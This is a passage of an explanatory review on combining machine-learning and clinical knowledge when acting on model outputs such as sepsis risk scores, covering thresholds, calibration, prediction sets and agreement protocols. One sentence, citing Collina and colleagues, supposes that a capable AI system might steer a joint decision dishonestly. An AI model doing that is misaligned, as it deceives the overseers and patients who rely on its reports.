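# Turning model uncertainty into decisions when machine-learning knowledge and domain knowledge sit with different people

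## From a model's score to an action: the steps and the knowledge each one needs

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Hospitals use such models for cancer, blood clots, heart disease and other conditions, and developers increasingly build them with machine learning, in which the program derives its rules from past cases. Using the estimate to decide whether to treat a patient takes two kinds of knowledge, which different people usually have. A model expert knows how the model was built and tested and how it can fail, but does not know the field in which it is used. A domain expert, such as a physician, is trained in that field but cannot assess the model. Either of them may be the overseer, meaning anyone with the duty and the power to accept, change or stop what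 the output leads to.

Suppose a model puts a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, at 15%. Someone must decide whether to start treatment or wait. Waiting is dangerous if the infection is real. In a cohort of 29,647 adults with presumed bacterial sepsis, *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* found lower 30-day mortality among those who got antibiotics in time. That association comes from observational data, like most evidence on this question, because trials of such urgent treatment are hard to run. Unnecessary antibiotics also do harm. The review *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients* lists kidney damage, *Clostridioides difficile* infection of the bowel and the spread of resistant bacteria. Whether a 15% risk justifies treatment depends on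 how bad the harms of waiting and of unnecessary treatment are, and on how reliable the estimate is.

### From the data to the bedside

Going from data to a decision about prescribing an antibiotic involves seven steps: choosing what to predict, training the model, checking it on local patients, setting a threshold, linking that threshold to an action, overriding the output in individual cases, and monitoring.

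Choosing what to predict takes both kinds of knowledge. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto does it. One team there set out to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant. While exploring the data, the team realised that every transplant patient had first gone on a waiting list, so predicting transplants would give the ward little new information. They changed the target to death or waitlisting. A data scientist working alone might well have kept the original target and been satisfied with the model's accuracy. The hospital also found that many clinicians had seen too little machine learning to usefully fill in its written form for proposing projects, so a data scientist now goes through the form with them.

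Even an agreed definition of sepsis can be easy to misread. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted a patient as septic if the record showed a culture of body fluid, at least two doses of antibiotics and a two-point worsening on an organ-failure scale. This definition leaves out septic patients whom nobody treated. Anyone reading the 15% ought to know that "sepsis" here means something closer to "sepsis that a clinician suspected".

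Training, which fits the model to past records, is mostly the model expert's work, but it also requires knowledge of ward routine. For example, a nurse may take a temperature at 8:00 and enter it at 8:40. If the developers train the model using the time of measurement, it learns from information that it will not have at that hour in live use. Yan and colleagues therefore favour the time of entry.

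Next, someone has to check the model on local patients for calibration and discrimination, two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If 200 patients get a risk of 15% and 30 of them develop sepsis, the model is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will have the condition above those who won't. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). An AUROC of 0.86 means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 86 times in 100. A model can have one property without the other. For example, halving every risk that a good model gives leaves the ranking unchanged, but a patient who belongs at 30% now shows 15%. Researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination,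 as the paper *Calibration* points out.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows why the check has to be local. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the second version. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage, but it is not an absolute probability (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Wong and colleagues evaluated the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37, so a score of 20 would have set off the alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. A model expert can do the arithmetic for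 such a check, but a physician has to confirm that the patients counted as sepsis cases in the local records really had sepsis.

The threshold is the score above which an alert goes off or an action follows. Its effect can be described by sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true. Tuttle and colleagues measured both at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system around Boston, during a silent trial, in which a model runs on live data but the hospital withholds its output from staff. At the cutoff of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one. A flagged patient at Tufts was therefore in much the same position as the patient with the 15% risk.

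Those figures count each hospital stay once. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same model at the same threshold hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, positive predictive value fell to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. A physician judging whether the alarm rate is tolerable needs to know which of the two measures is being reported, and a model expert would probably have to raise the question.

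The model expert can't settle the threshold either. At the Toronto hospital the data scientists give the clinical team a menu, and Yan and colleagues print a hypothetical one, covering ten months in which 205 patients had the outcome:

| Threshold | Alerts | True cases flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.192 | 494 | 154 | 75% | 31% |
| 0.586 | 72 | 39 | 19% | 54% |

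If each alert calls in a scarce palliative-care specialist, the team may prefer seven alerts a month and accept missing most cases. If the ward staff look at the patient first, 49 alerts a month may be manageable. The choice of threshold depends on what happens after an alert, and *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a review of a different group of models, argues that setting a threshold is part of clinical design. Decision theory has a formula for calculating the threshold from how bad a false alert is relative to a missed case, but someone has to make that judgement, and the formula works only if the predicted risks are calibrated.

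Choosing the action is the step that most clearly belongs to the domain expert. The review *Sepsis* gives the 2026 recommendations of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international guideline body. The campaign recommends antibiotics, ideally within an hour, if the patient is in shock or sepsis is probable. For possible sepsis without shock, it recommends a rapid investigation, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. A physician has to judge which of these responses a given alert should trigger and whether the ward has the staff for it.

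Overriding the output in a single case also requires both kinds of knowledge, and within minutes. The physician may know something missing from the record, for example that the patient's heart is racing because of bad news. But medical training doesn't reveal that the Epic model's scores in the first hour are unreliable for patients without a blood count. Epic advises evaluators to set those scores aside, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan fell into this category. Even a physician who knows sepsis well could therefore be wrongly reassured by a low score.

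The last step is monitoring, which continues for as long as the model is in use because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, with an alarm set at 10% risk. On patients from 2017–2019, the model missed one more sepsis case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, than it had on patients from 2008–2010.

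Shift can also come suddenly, and then it is hard to recognise. In April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first Epic sepsis model because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day had risen from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The model may have been failing on a new disease, or it may have been working properly on wards that had cancelled routine surgery and kept the sickest patients. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show which explanation is right. The nurses saw that something was wrong, but finding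 the cause would have required someone who could examine the model.

Outcomes don't fully settle such questions, because clinicians who act on a warning may prevent the event, which makes the warning look false in the statistics. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) try to correct for this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. To interpret a monitoring report, an overseer has to know both how the model works and what the staff did with its alerts.

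### Two reasons to doubt the 15%

Suppose first that the model is well calibrated and the 15% is right. Of 100 such patients, 15 will develop sepsis and 85 will not, and nobody can tell which group this patient belongs to. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning chance that remains even with the best possible model. A physician who orders antibiotics at 15% will usually learn later that the patient had no sepsis, but the order may still have been right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, therefore object to grading decisions by their outcomes. They add that plain accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Calibrated probabilities avoid this second problem because each decision-maker can choose how heavily to weigh each kind of error.

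But the 15% may itself be wrong for this patient, which is epistemic uncertainty. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, divide it into three parts. Estimation uncertainty comes from the particular sample of patients in the training data, model uncertainty from the developers' choices of method, and applicability uncertainty from differences in measurement and population between the place of training and the place of use. To see how much each part matters in diagnosing ovarian cancer, they combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of handling the data, and three hospitals from which to draw training patients. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

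With 10,000 patients in each (partly synthetic) training set, varying only the sample made little difference. The middle 95% of the risk estimates for a patient spanned 0.04 on average. When the other choices varied too, the average span was 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99, yet the average AUROC stayed at 0.92 or 0.93. At a risk threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about what to do with a given patient. More data barely helped, as the figure was 12% with 400 training patients. Ovarian cancer was common in this group (37%), which widens the spans, so they would probably be narrower for a rare event such as sepsis. Even then, the decision can depend on which model is used if the threshold falls within a patient's range of estimates. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) gives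 an example from diagnosing blood clots in the leg. Three models with the same AUROC of 0.84 estimated one patient's risk at 0.011, 0.012 and 0.028, so only the third put the patient above the customary threshold of 0.02.

Physicians know the first kind of uncertainty well, having seen similar patients fare differently. The second kind is mostly hidden from them, because a hospital buys one model and never sees the others that the developers could have built. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should come with an indication of their uncertainty, and shows that it can affect the decision. In its example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy at a risk of 0.05 or more. The model's equation gives him 0.051, but averaging over the uncertainty in its parameters gives 0.047. However, an interval based on this kind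 of uncertainty captures only the effect of the training sample. In the ovarian experiment with 10,000 patients, that was about a tenth of the full spread, so a narrow interval beside the 15% could reassure a physician more than it should. Model experts see more of the problem, but they may not know whether the local laboratory measures something differently, which ward staff may be able to tell them.

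Barreñada and colleagues argue that a rule based on a model can benefit patients on average even though individual estimates are unstable, and that this average benefit is enough to justify using the rule. Nearly every patient's estimate is uncertain, so a good override needs a reason to think the estimate is too high or too low for that particular patient.

### What an overseer has to know

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which an exhausted or hopelessly bored overseer lacks. Fitting intentions means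 wanting to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due. All four come in degrees. The paper argues for this definition, but nobody has measured whether patients fare better where the conditions hold. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary with similar requirements: knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene.

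The physician with the 15% patient may well satisfy three of the four conditions, being able to order the antibiotics or not, being awake, and wanting the patient to live. Divided knowledge undermines the remaining condition, epistemic access. According to Sterz and colleagues, this includes knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in, what the risks and benefits are, how one can intervene, what each intervention would cause, and which of those effects is most desirable. The model expert has the knowledge at the beginning of that list, and the domain expert has the knowledge at the end. The definition requires only enough knowledge for the task, but one person must have all of it, so a physician and a data scientist who each have half would both fail. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions, and leave the responsibility of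 a group as such for a later extension.

One approach is to require people who have both machine-learning and domain knowledge. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, argues that people with oversight duties must understand both the AI system and the clinical workflow. Because such people are scarce, another approach is to divide the work, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) do in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A radiologist corrects individual reports in real time, a system designer watches for declining performance over many cases, and a compliance officer can require retraining. This division suits steps that need only one kind of knowledge. It helps less with setting the threshold and deciding whether to override the model in a single case, which need both kinds at once, unless the people involved can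 share what they know.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small-scale example of what happens when knowledge about a model doesn't reach the people overseeing it. Four small groups from psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Many participants checked every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They asked for insight into what the system was good and bad at, and for contact with other overseers.

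### Ways of bringing the knowledge together

Hospitals and researchers have tried several arrangements. The domain expert may work alone with the score, perhaps with an explanation or an uncertainty estimate beside it. This is quick but leaves the gap in epistemic access unchanged. An intermediary who interprets the output and passes it to the decision-maker can bring some knowledge of the model to individual cases, as nurses do in Sepsis Watch, a programme at Duke University Hospital. A review board is a standing committee of several professions that approves, adjusts or withdraws models. It can deliberate over targets, thresholds and monitoring reports, but it does not meet to handle individual alerts. With AI assistance, a second system helps the overseer, for instance by criticising the first system's answer. This could cover every case, but someone would also have to understand the second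 system's errors.

The evidence on these arrangements is of very different kinds. Theory can show when combined knowledge should outperform the better-informed party alone. Experiments on individuals and groups control who knows what, as does much of the research on scalable oversight, which develops methods for supervising AI on tasks that a human supervisor could not judge unaided. Field studies observe intermediaries at work. The evidence on review boards is mainly case reports and surveys, and there are also case reports from flood forecasting and from AI developers' assessments of biological risk. Laws and official guidance determine who has to answer for the decision.

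## What theory says about combining divided knowledge

Decision theory has a short rule for turning a probability into an action. Suppose a physician must either give a patient antibiotics now or wait, and the patient's probability of sepsis is p. Treatment is unnecessary with probability 1 − p, and it then costs C_FP, the cost of a false alarm. Waiting is a mistake with probability p, and it then costs C_FN, the cost of a miss. "Cost" here covers every kind of harm, not only money. The expected cost of treating is (1 − p) × C_FP and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_FN, so treating is the better choice whenever

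p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. A model expert can vouch for p, and a domain expert can vouch for the two costs. In theory, then, they can combine their knowledge without either having to learn the other's field.

C_FN is harder to state than it looks because it includes only the harm that treatment would have prevented, and treatment doesn't save everyone. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example that assigns a harm of 15 to a cancer that is found and treated, 95 to a cancer that is missed, and 5 to an unneeded intervention. C_FN is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Estimating the 15 requires knowing how well the treatment works.

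Physicians who find such numbers artificial can work backwards from a threshold they already use. A threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* describes a hypothetical guideline panel that wants aggressive treatment after a heart attack if the risk of death exceeds 2%, which implies a ratio of 49 to 1. For cholesterol-lowering statins, a suggested threshold of 7.5% implies about 12 to 1, according to *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*. A threshold above 0.5, like the higher option on the Toronto hospital's menu, implies that a false alarm is worse than a miss, which makes sense only if each alert uses up a scarce resource.

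### Two ways to get the threshold rule wrong

Suppose the physicians on a ward judge a missed case of sepsis to be nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 9, the threshold for giving antibiotics is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, so a patient with a score of 0.15 should get them. A second hospital then adopts both the model and the threshold. Its patients are different, and only 5% of those who score 0.15 have sepsis. Of 1,000 such patients, 50 have sepsis and 950 do not, so treating them all causes 950 units of harm and waiting causes 50 × 9 = 450. A clinician who trusts the score expects 850 units from treating and 1,350 from waiting, and therefore treats. This does more than twice as much harm as waiting, even though the clinician weighed misses against false alarms correctly.

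Model experts can make the opposite error. A data scientist who leaves the threshold at 0.5, a common default in software, in effect treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. Take 1,000 patients with a true risk of 0.2, which the model estimates correctly. At a threshold of 0.5 nobody gets treatment, and the 200 missed cases cause 1,800 units of harm. Treating everyone would have caused 800. The probabilities were correct, but the threshold misstated the relative harm of the two errors, and the loss per patient was twice as large as at the second hospital.

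Researchers often measure such losses as net benefit. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* calculates this as the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the second share multiplied by t/(1 − t). The 1,000 patients at the second hospital have a net benefit of 0.05 − 0.95/9, or about −0.06, whereas treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains that a model that overestimates risk can be worse than treating nobody, typically when the threshold is above the disease's overall rate. A model that underestimates risk can be worse than treating everybody, typically when the threshold is below that rate.

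For a single decision, a risk score needs to be calibrated only at the decision threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that no recalibrated version of a score has a higher net benefit at a given threshold if, and only if, the score is calibrated at that threshold. If the threshold is 0.10, for example, reporting 0.70 for a true risk of 0.50 does no damage, because both numbers call for treatment. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise finds that miscalibration matters most for risks close to the threshold. The model expert's work is therefore less separate from the domain expert's than the formula suggests, because the model expert can't tell where calibration matters until the domain expert has decided how bad each kind of error is.

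As with the Toronto menu, the harm from errors also depends on what an alert triggers. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in hospital among neurological intensive-care patients. At its operating threshold, nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high-risk survived to discharge. The paper therefore warns against using the threshold to limit or withdraw treatment, where a false alarm could lead to the death of a patient who would have survived.

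### What a yes/no answer leaves out

A calibrated probability leaves the user to weigh the errors, so two hospital units can rightly treat the same patient differently. One unit may consider a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a treatment threshold of 0.05. Another, which treats many patients with weak kidneys, may consider a miss only four times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.20. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.15 gets antibiotics in the first unit but not in the second. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that a user who wants the best average outcome from a calibrated forecast alone can do no better than act as if the forecast were true. This is because the losses the user calculates from a calibrated forecast match, on average, the losses that follow.

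Much of this disappears if the model reports only "alert" or "no alert". Suppose the hospital has set the alarm at 0.10, and half of the flagged patients have a risk of 0.12 and half a risk of 0.60. The unit with the threshold of 0.20 knows from past records that 36% of alerts are true. It also knows how much loss each kind of error causes, but it can't tell which flagged patients have the lower risk, so it treats them all because 36% is above 20%. For every 1,000 patients at 0.12, this means 880 unnecessary treatments and a loss of 880 units, whereas waiting would have meant 120 missed cases at 4 units each, a loss of 480.

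### Prediction sets

Calibration becomes much harder when a model chooses among many answers instead of two, because, as Hullman and colleagues note, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by not requiring exact probabilities. It turns the model's output into a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen average rate, such as 90%. The usual version is called split conformal prediction.

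1. The developers set aside some patients with known diagnoses whom they did not use to train the model. Say there are 99.
2. For each of these patients they calculate a non-conformity score, which is high if the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff. (In general, the rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will accept and n is the number of patients.) Say the cutoff is 0.85.
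4. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new patient 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.25 for heart failure, 0.12 for a blood clot in the lung and 0.08 for anything else, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The method assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the 99, which roughly means that all 100 were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces larger sets.

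The 90% is an average over patients. If the list has a 95% chance of containing the true diagnosis for 900 routine patients and a 45% chance for 100 complicated ones, the overall rate is exactly 90%, but the list misses the true diagnosis for most complicated patients. The 90% is also an average over the possible choices of the 99 patients, so an unlucky choice can leave a hospital below it. A guarantee for each individual patient is impossible without further assumptions about the data, yet Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers sometimes call these sets "personalized". Guarantees for chosen groups of patients are possible but need more data. If a hospital uses a cutoff calculated on another hospital's patients, exchangeability may fail, and the 90% guarantee would then no longer hold, just as the score of 0.15 lost its meaning in the earlier example.

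Hullman and colleagues' main objection is that the set does not show which of its members are more likely, so even a physician who accepts the 90% cannot work out from it how to choose among them for the best average outcome. In their example, three possible conditions have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set contains only the two rarer ones. One reader keeps the prior odds between those two and puts the rarest at about 0.32. Another divides the probability equally and puts it at 0.50. If treating the rarest condition is worthwhile only when its probability is above 0.40, the second reader treats it and the first does not. Both figures are probably wrong, because the correct one depends on how often this particular set comes up with each condition, which neither reader knows.

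Sometimes a set is useless because the diagnoses in it call for completely different responses. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2024) shows a standard set of nine diagnoses for a patient with skin cancer, some benign and some malignant. The paper's method penalises such mixtures using a hierarchy of skin diseases drawn up by experts. It returns five diagnoses for the same patient, all malignant, with the same average coverage. The domain experts here contribute before the model is in use, by describing which diagnoses belong together.

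Kiyani and colleagues had offered a defence of prediction sets a month before Hullman and colleagues' paper appeared. Their decision-maker is risk-averse, and instead of the best average outcome wants the highest level of utility that is guaranteed with, say, 90% probability. Someone who has only a prediction set and this goal should look at the worst outcome of each action across the set and choose the action whose worst outcome is best. The paper tests this max-min rule on chest X-rays with the following utilities, where 10 is best:

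| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst outcome is 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine and 7 for more tests, so the rule selects more tests.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that even a risk-averse decision-maker who knew all the true probabilities could do no better than apply the max-min rule to a suitably optimised set, so such a set contains all the information this person needs. Any set with the right coverage gives a valid guarantee, but only the optimised set gives the highest one, as *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) explains. Optimising the set requires the table of utilities, so a hospital that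 buys a model with ready-made sets, designed without its physicians' judgement of how harmful each mistake would be, doesn't get the benefit of the theorem.

In the X-ray experiment, acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility, but it led to no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. The risk-averse method brought this below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. That is a large gain in safety for a small loss in utility, if one accepts the utility table, which Kiyani and colleagues made with the help of AI. They leave open what happens if the utilities are wrong.

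A later paper from the same group, *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), points out a further limit. When a guarantee covers all decisions together, the safe ones can hide the risks of a dangerous action. A 90% guarantee over 1,000 patients allows 100 bad outcomes, so if 50 of those patients have surgery, all 50 operations could go badly. The paper's method gives each action its own guarantee, though it may fall back on a safe default in borderline cases.

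The other limit is that the max-min rule ignores everything outside the set, however bad, as Wang and Dobriban (2026) point out in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*. In the earlier example the set left out the blood clot. Suppose that treating only for pneumonia and heart failure has a worst loss of 10 inside the set but a loss of 500 if the patient has a clot, and that adding a scan makes these losses 15 and 30. Under the max-min rule the patient gets no scan, because 10 is less than 15. Wang and Dobriban's rule takes the worst loss inside the set and adds the error rate, here 0.1, times the extra loss outside it. That gives 10 + 0.1 × 490 = 59 without the scan and 15 + 0.1 × 15 = 16.5 with it, so the patient gets the scan. The derivation assumes that the coverage holds for each kind of patient, which is rarely achievable, but in their experiments the rule also reduced critical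 mistakes with ordinary sets.

The two positions partly overlap. Kiyani and colleagues accept that calibrated probabilities are right for someone who wants the best average outcome. Hullman and colleagues accept that risk aversion may be reasonable in medicine, and they mention that experiments have found only small differences between prediction sets and other displays. The argument for sets seems strongest where nobody can supply calibrated probabilities. Where someone can, a physician who treats one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms has already accounted for the severity of the rare disaster.

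### When two parties exchange predictions

Neither a probability nor a set includes what only the physician has noticed. Suppose 1,000 patients have a correct sepsis score of 0.15, and 200 of them have mottled skin, which nobody enters in the record. Of these 200, 100 have sepsis, and of the other 800, 50 do. If a false alarm again counts as one unit of harm and a miss as nine, treating everyone causes 850 units. Treating only the patients with mottled skin causes 550 units, 100 from false alarms and 450 from misses. But the physician at the bedside doesn't know that half of these patients with mottled skin have sepsis. Mottled skin often occurs with low blood pressure, which the score may already reflect, so a physician who raises the score because of the skin could count the same evidence twice.

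Economists and computer scientists have studied whether two parties can combine what they know by exchanging predictions alone. This work goes back to Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem. It concerns two people who start with the same prior probabilities, observe different things and update correctly by Bayes' rule. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Later work showed that people can reach this agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates, because each announcement reveals something about what the speaker saw.

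A physician and a computer model don't share a prior, and neither updates perfectly. Instead of assuming otherwise, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires a condition called conversation calibration. For example, among all the patients for whom the physician has just put the probability of disease at 0.3 and the model answers 0.2, about 20% should have the disease. Answers should match the actual rate of disease in this way for every pair of estimates, whether the model is answering the physician or the physician is answering the model. If both parties meet this condition, they come to agree on most cases, and the agreed predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones.

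The theorem limits the number of rounds to 1/(ε²δ), where ε is the largest gap that still counts as agreement and δ is the share of cases in which the parties may fail to agree. With both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. If the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the limit falls to 100, with the gap now measured in utility. These are worst-case limits, so real conversations might be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would be short enough for a hospital ward.

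Two people can also agree without having combined their knowledge. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Alice sees a random bit xA and Bob sees a random bit xB, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is y = xA + xB mod 2, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Whatever bit they see, Alice and Bob each put the probability that y = 1 at 50%. They agree at once, both are perfectly calibrated, and further rounds change nothing. If they told each other their bits, they would know y for certain.

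Something similar could happen in a hospital where half the laboratories record a positive test as 1 and the other half record it as 0. Ward staff see the digit, and a data engineer knows which laboratory uses which code. If half the patients have the disease, and the codes are unrelated to who has it, the staff and the engineer can each predict only a 50% chance that a patient has it. Under the nine-to-one rule, they would treat everyone, including 500 healthy people in every 1,000. The engineer could prevent all 500 errors by telling the staff which code each laboratory uses, but a protocol that allows only predictions would not permit this.

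The 2025 paper rules such cases out with a condition called weak learning. If some predictor that uses both parties' information does better than always guessing the average, then at least one party must have a predictor that does so using only their own information, if only slightly. The condition fails for the two bits, since neither bit alone helps predict the outcome. It holds if the joint predictor is a weighted sum of the two parties' observations, with limits on the size of the weights. Such a sum splits into Alice's part and Bob's part, and if the whole is correlated with the outcome, at least one part must be too. Given weak learning, Collina and colleagues prove that over many cases the final predictions are about as accurate as those of the best joint predictor of the chosen kind. They also prove that an approach like theirs needs the condition.

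Talking back and forth matters even in these easier cases. Suppose Bob has a blood test result that contains a measurement error, and Alice knows only the error. Alone, she can do no better than predict the average, so her opening prediction adds no information to a formula that combines it with Bob's. But once Bob announces a prediction based on the flawed result, Alice can correct it. The 2025 paper proves that for some data, no formula that combines the parties' separate best predictions can match the best joint predictor, even when all the predictors are weighted sums.

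It also matters whether the parties exchange recommendations or probabilities. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) construct a problem that the parties can solve by exchanging probabilities but not by exchanging recommendations. In one case, Alice's evidence puts the probability at 0.70, above the threshold of 0.5, so she recommends action. Bob has unfavourable evidence, which lowers the probability to 0.55. If he can only give a recommendation, he also says "act", as he would have with favourable evidence, so Alice learns nothing. If he says "0.55", she can work out what he saw, combine it with a fact she could not use before, and reach the correct probability of 0.45, which means they should not act. With recommendations only, the pair chooses wrongly in a quarter of all cases.

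The advantage depends on calibration. Shi and colleagues had pairs of language models solve mazes, each seeing half of the map. Stated probabilities generally worked no better than recommended moves. After the researchers corrected the probabilities using past outcomes, success at least doubled for all four models. For one model, however, a crude rule that suppressed rarely correct moves did about as well. In separate tests with small trained networks, the researchers distorted the messages by making the confidence wrong and pulling each answer towards the previous speaker's. Performance then got worse with each round. A physician who drifts towards the model's number could have the same effect, though the experiments involved no people.

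### Whether a hospital meets the conditions

The guarantees for parties without a shared prior hold over a long run of cases. If the physician and the model both round their estimates to tenths, there are about 100 combinations of answers in each round, and each combination needs enough patients to check whether the estimates are accurate. The lower threshold on the Toronto hospital's menu would produce about 590 alerts a year, or six per combination, before dividing them among the physicians on duty. A model used in many hospitals may collect enough cases to stay calibrated, but an individual physician probably can't, and the theorems require both to be calibrated. The theorems also apply to a single conversation, but only between perfect Bayesian reasoners with the same correct prior, conditions that a data scientist and a physician are very unlikely to meet.

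Both parties must also learn the true outcome after each case, and hospitals often can't provide it. In sepsis records, the outcome depends partly on what clinicians suspected and treated. In intensive care, predicting that a patient will die may even contribute to the death. Statisticians can correct for some of this. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calibrates its sets using only past patients whose doctors happened to choose the action that the new policy recommends, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to get it. This requires a record or good estimate of how likely each treatment was, and it leaves fewer cases to learn from.

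Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols assume both parties are honest, which might fail if a capable AI system had reasons to steer the result. They also note that their 2025 paper contains no experiments, and they expect realistic tests with people to be difficult. The protocols do not connect easily to the other tools in this field either. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that turning the agreed beliefs into useful prediction sets is still not straightforward.

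A more basic difficulty is that having different information about a case differs from having different expertise. Alice and Bob observe different facts about the same patient, and each can turn them into a prediction. This describes the physician and the model fairly well, but not the physician and the model expert, who has usually never seen the patient and has no separate prediction to offer. The model expert knows instead that the score is three times too high at this hospital, or that it is unreliable without a blood count. Because such knowledge applies to many patients, it is better to put it into the model or a written warning than to negotiate it patient by patient.

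The physician's knowledge of how bad each kind of error is doesn't fit the protocols either. Outcomes can show that a probability was wrong, but not that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. When the parties exchange recommended actions, the theorems assume the utilities are known, so someone has to state them before the conversation begins. For the second hospital in the sepsis example, the theory requires only that someone compare past scores with outcomes, that someone state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that both results reach the same person. It takes experiments, including psychologists' hidden-profile studies of groups, to find out whether people who may talk freely do share what only they know.

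## Experiments on experts who cannot check the model

The simplest situation to study is one clinician with a patient's record, a model's answer and nobody to ask about the model. Researchers can deliberately make the answer wrong and see whether the clinician notices. Most participants in these experiments know the medicine but not how the model works.

### When the advice is wrong

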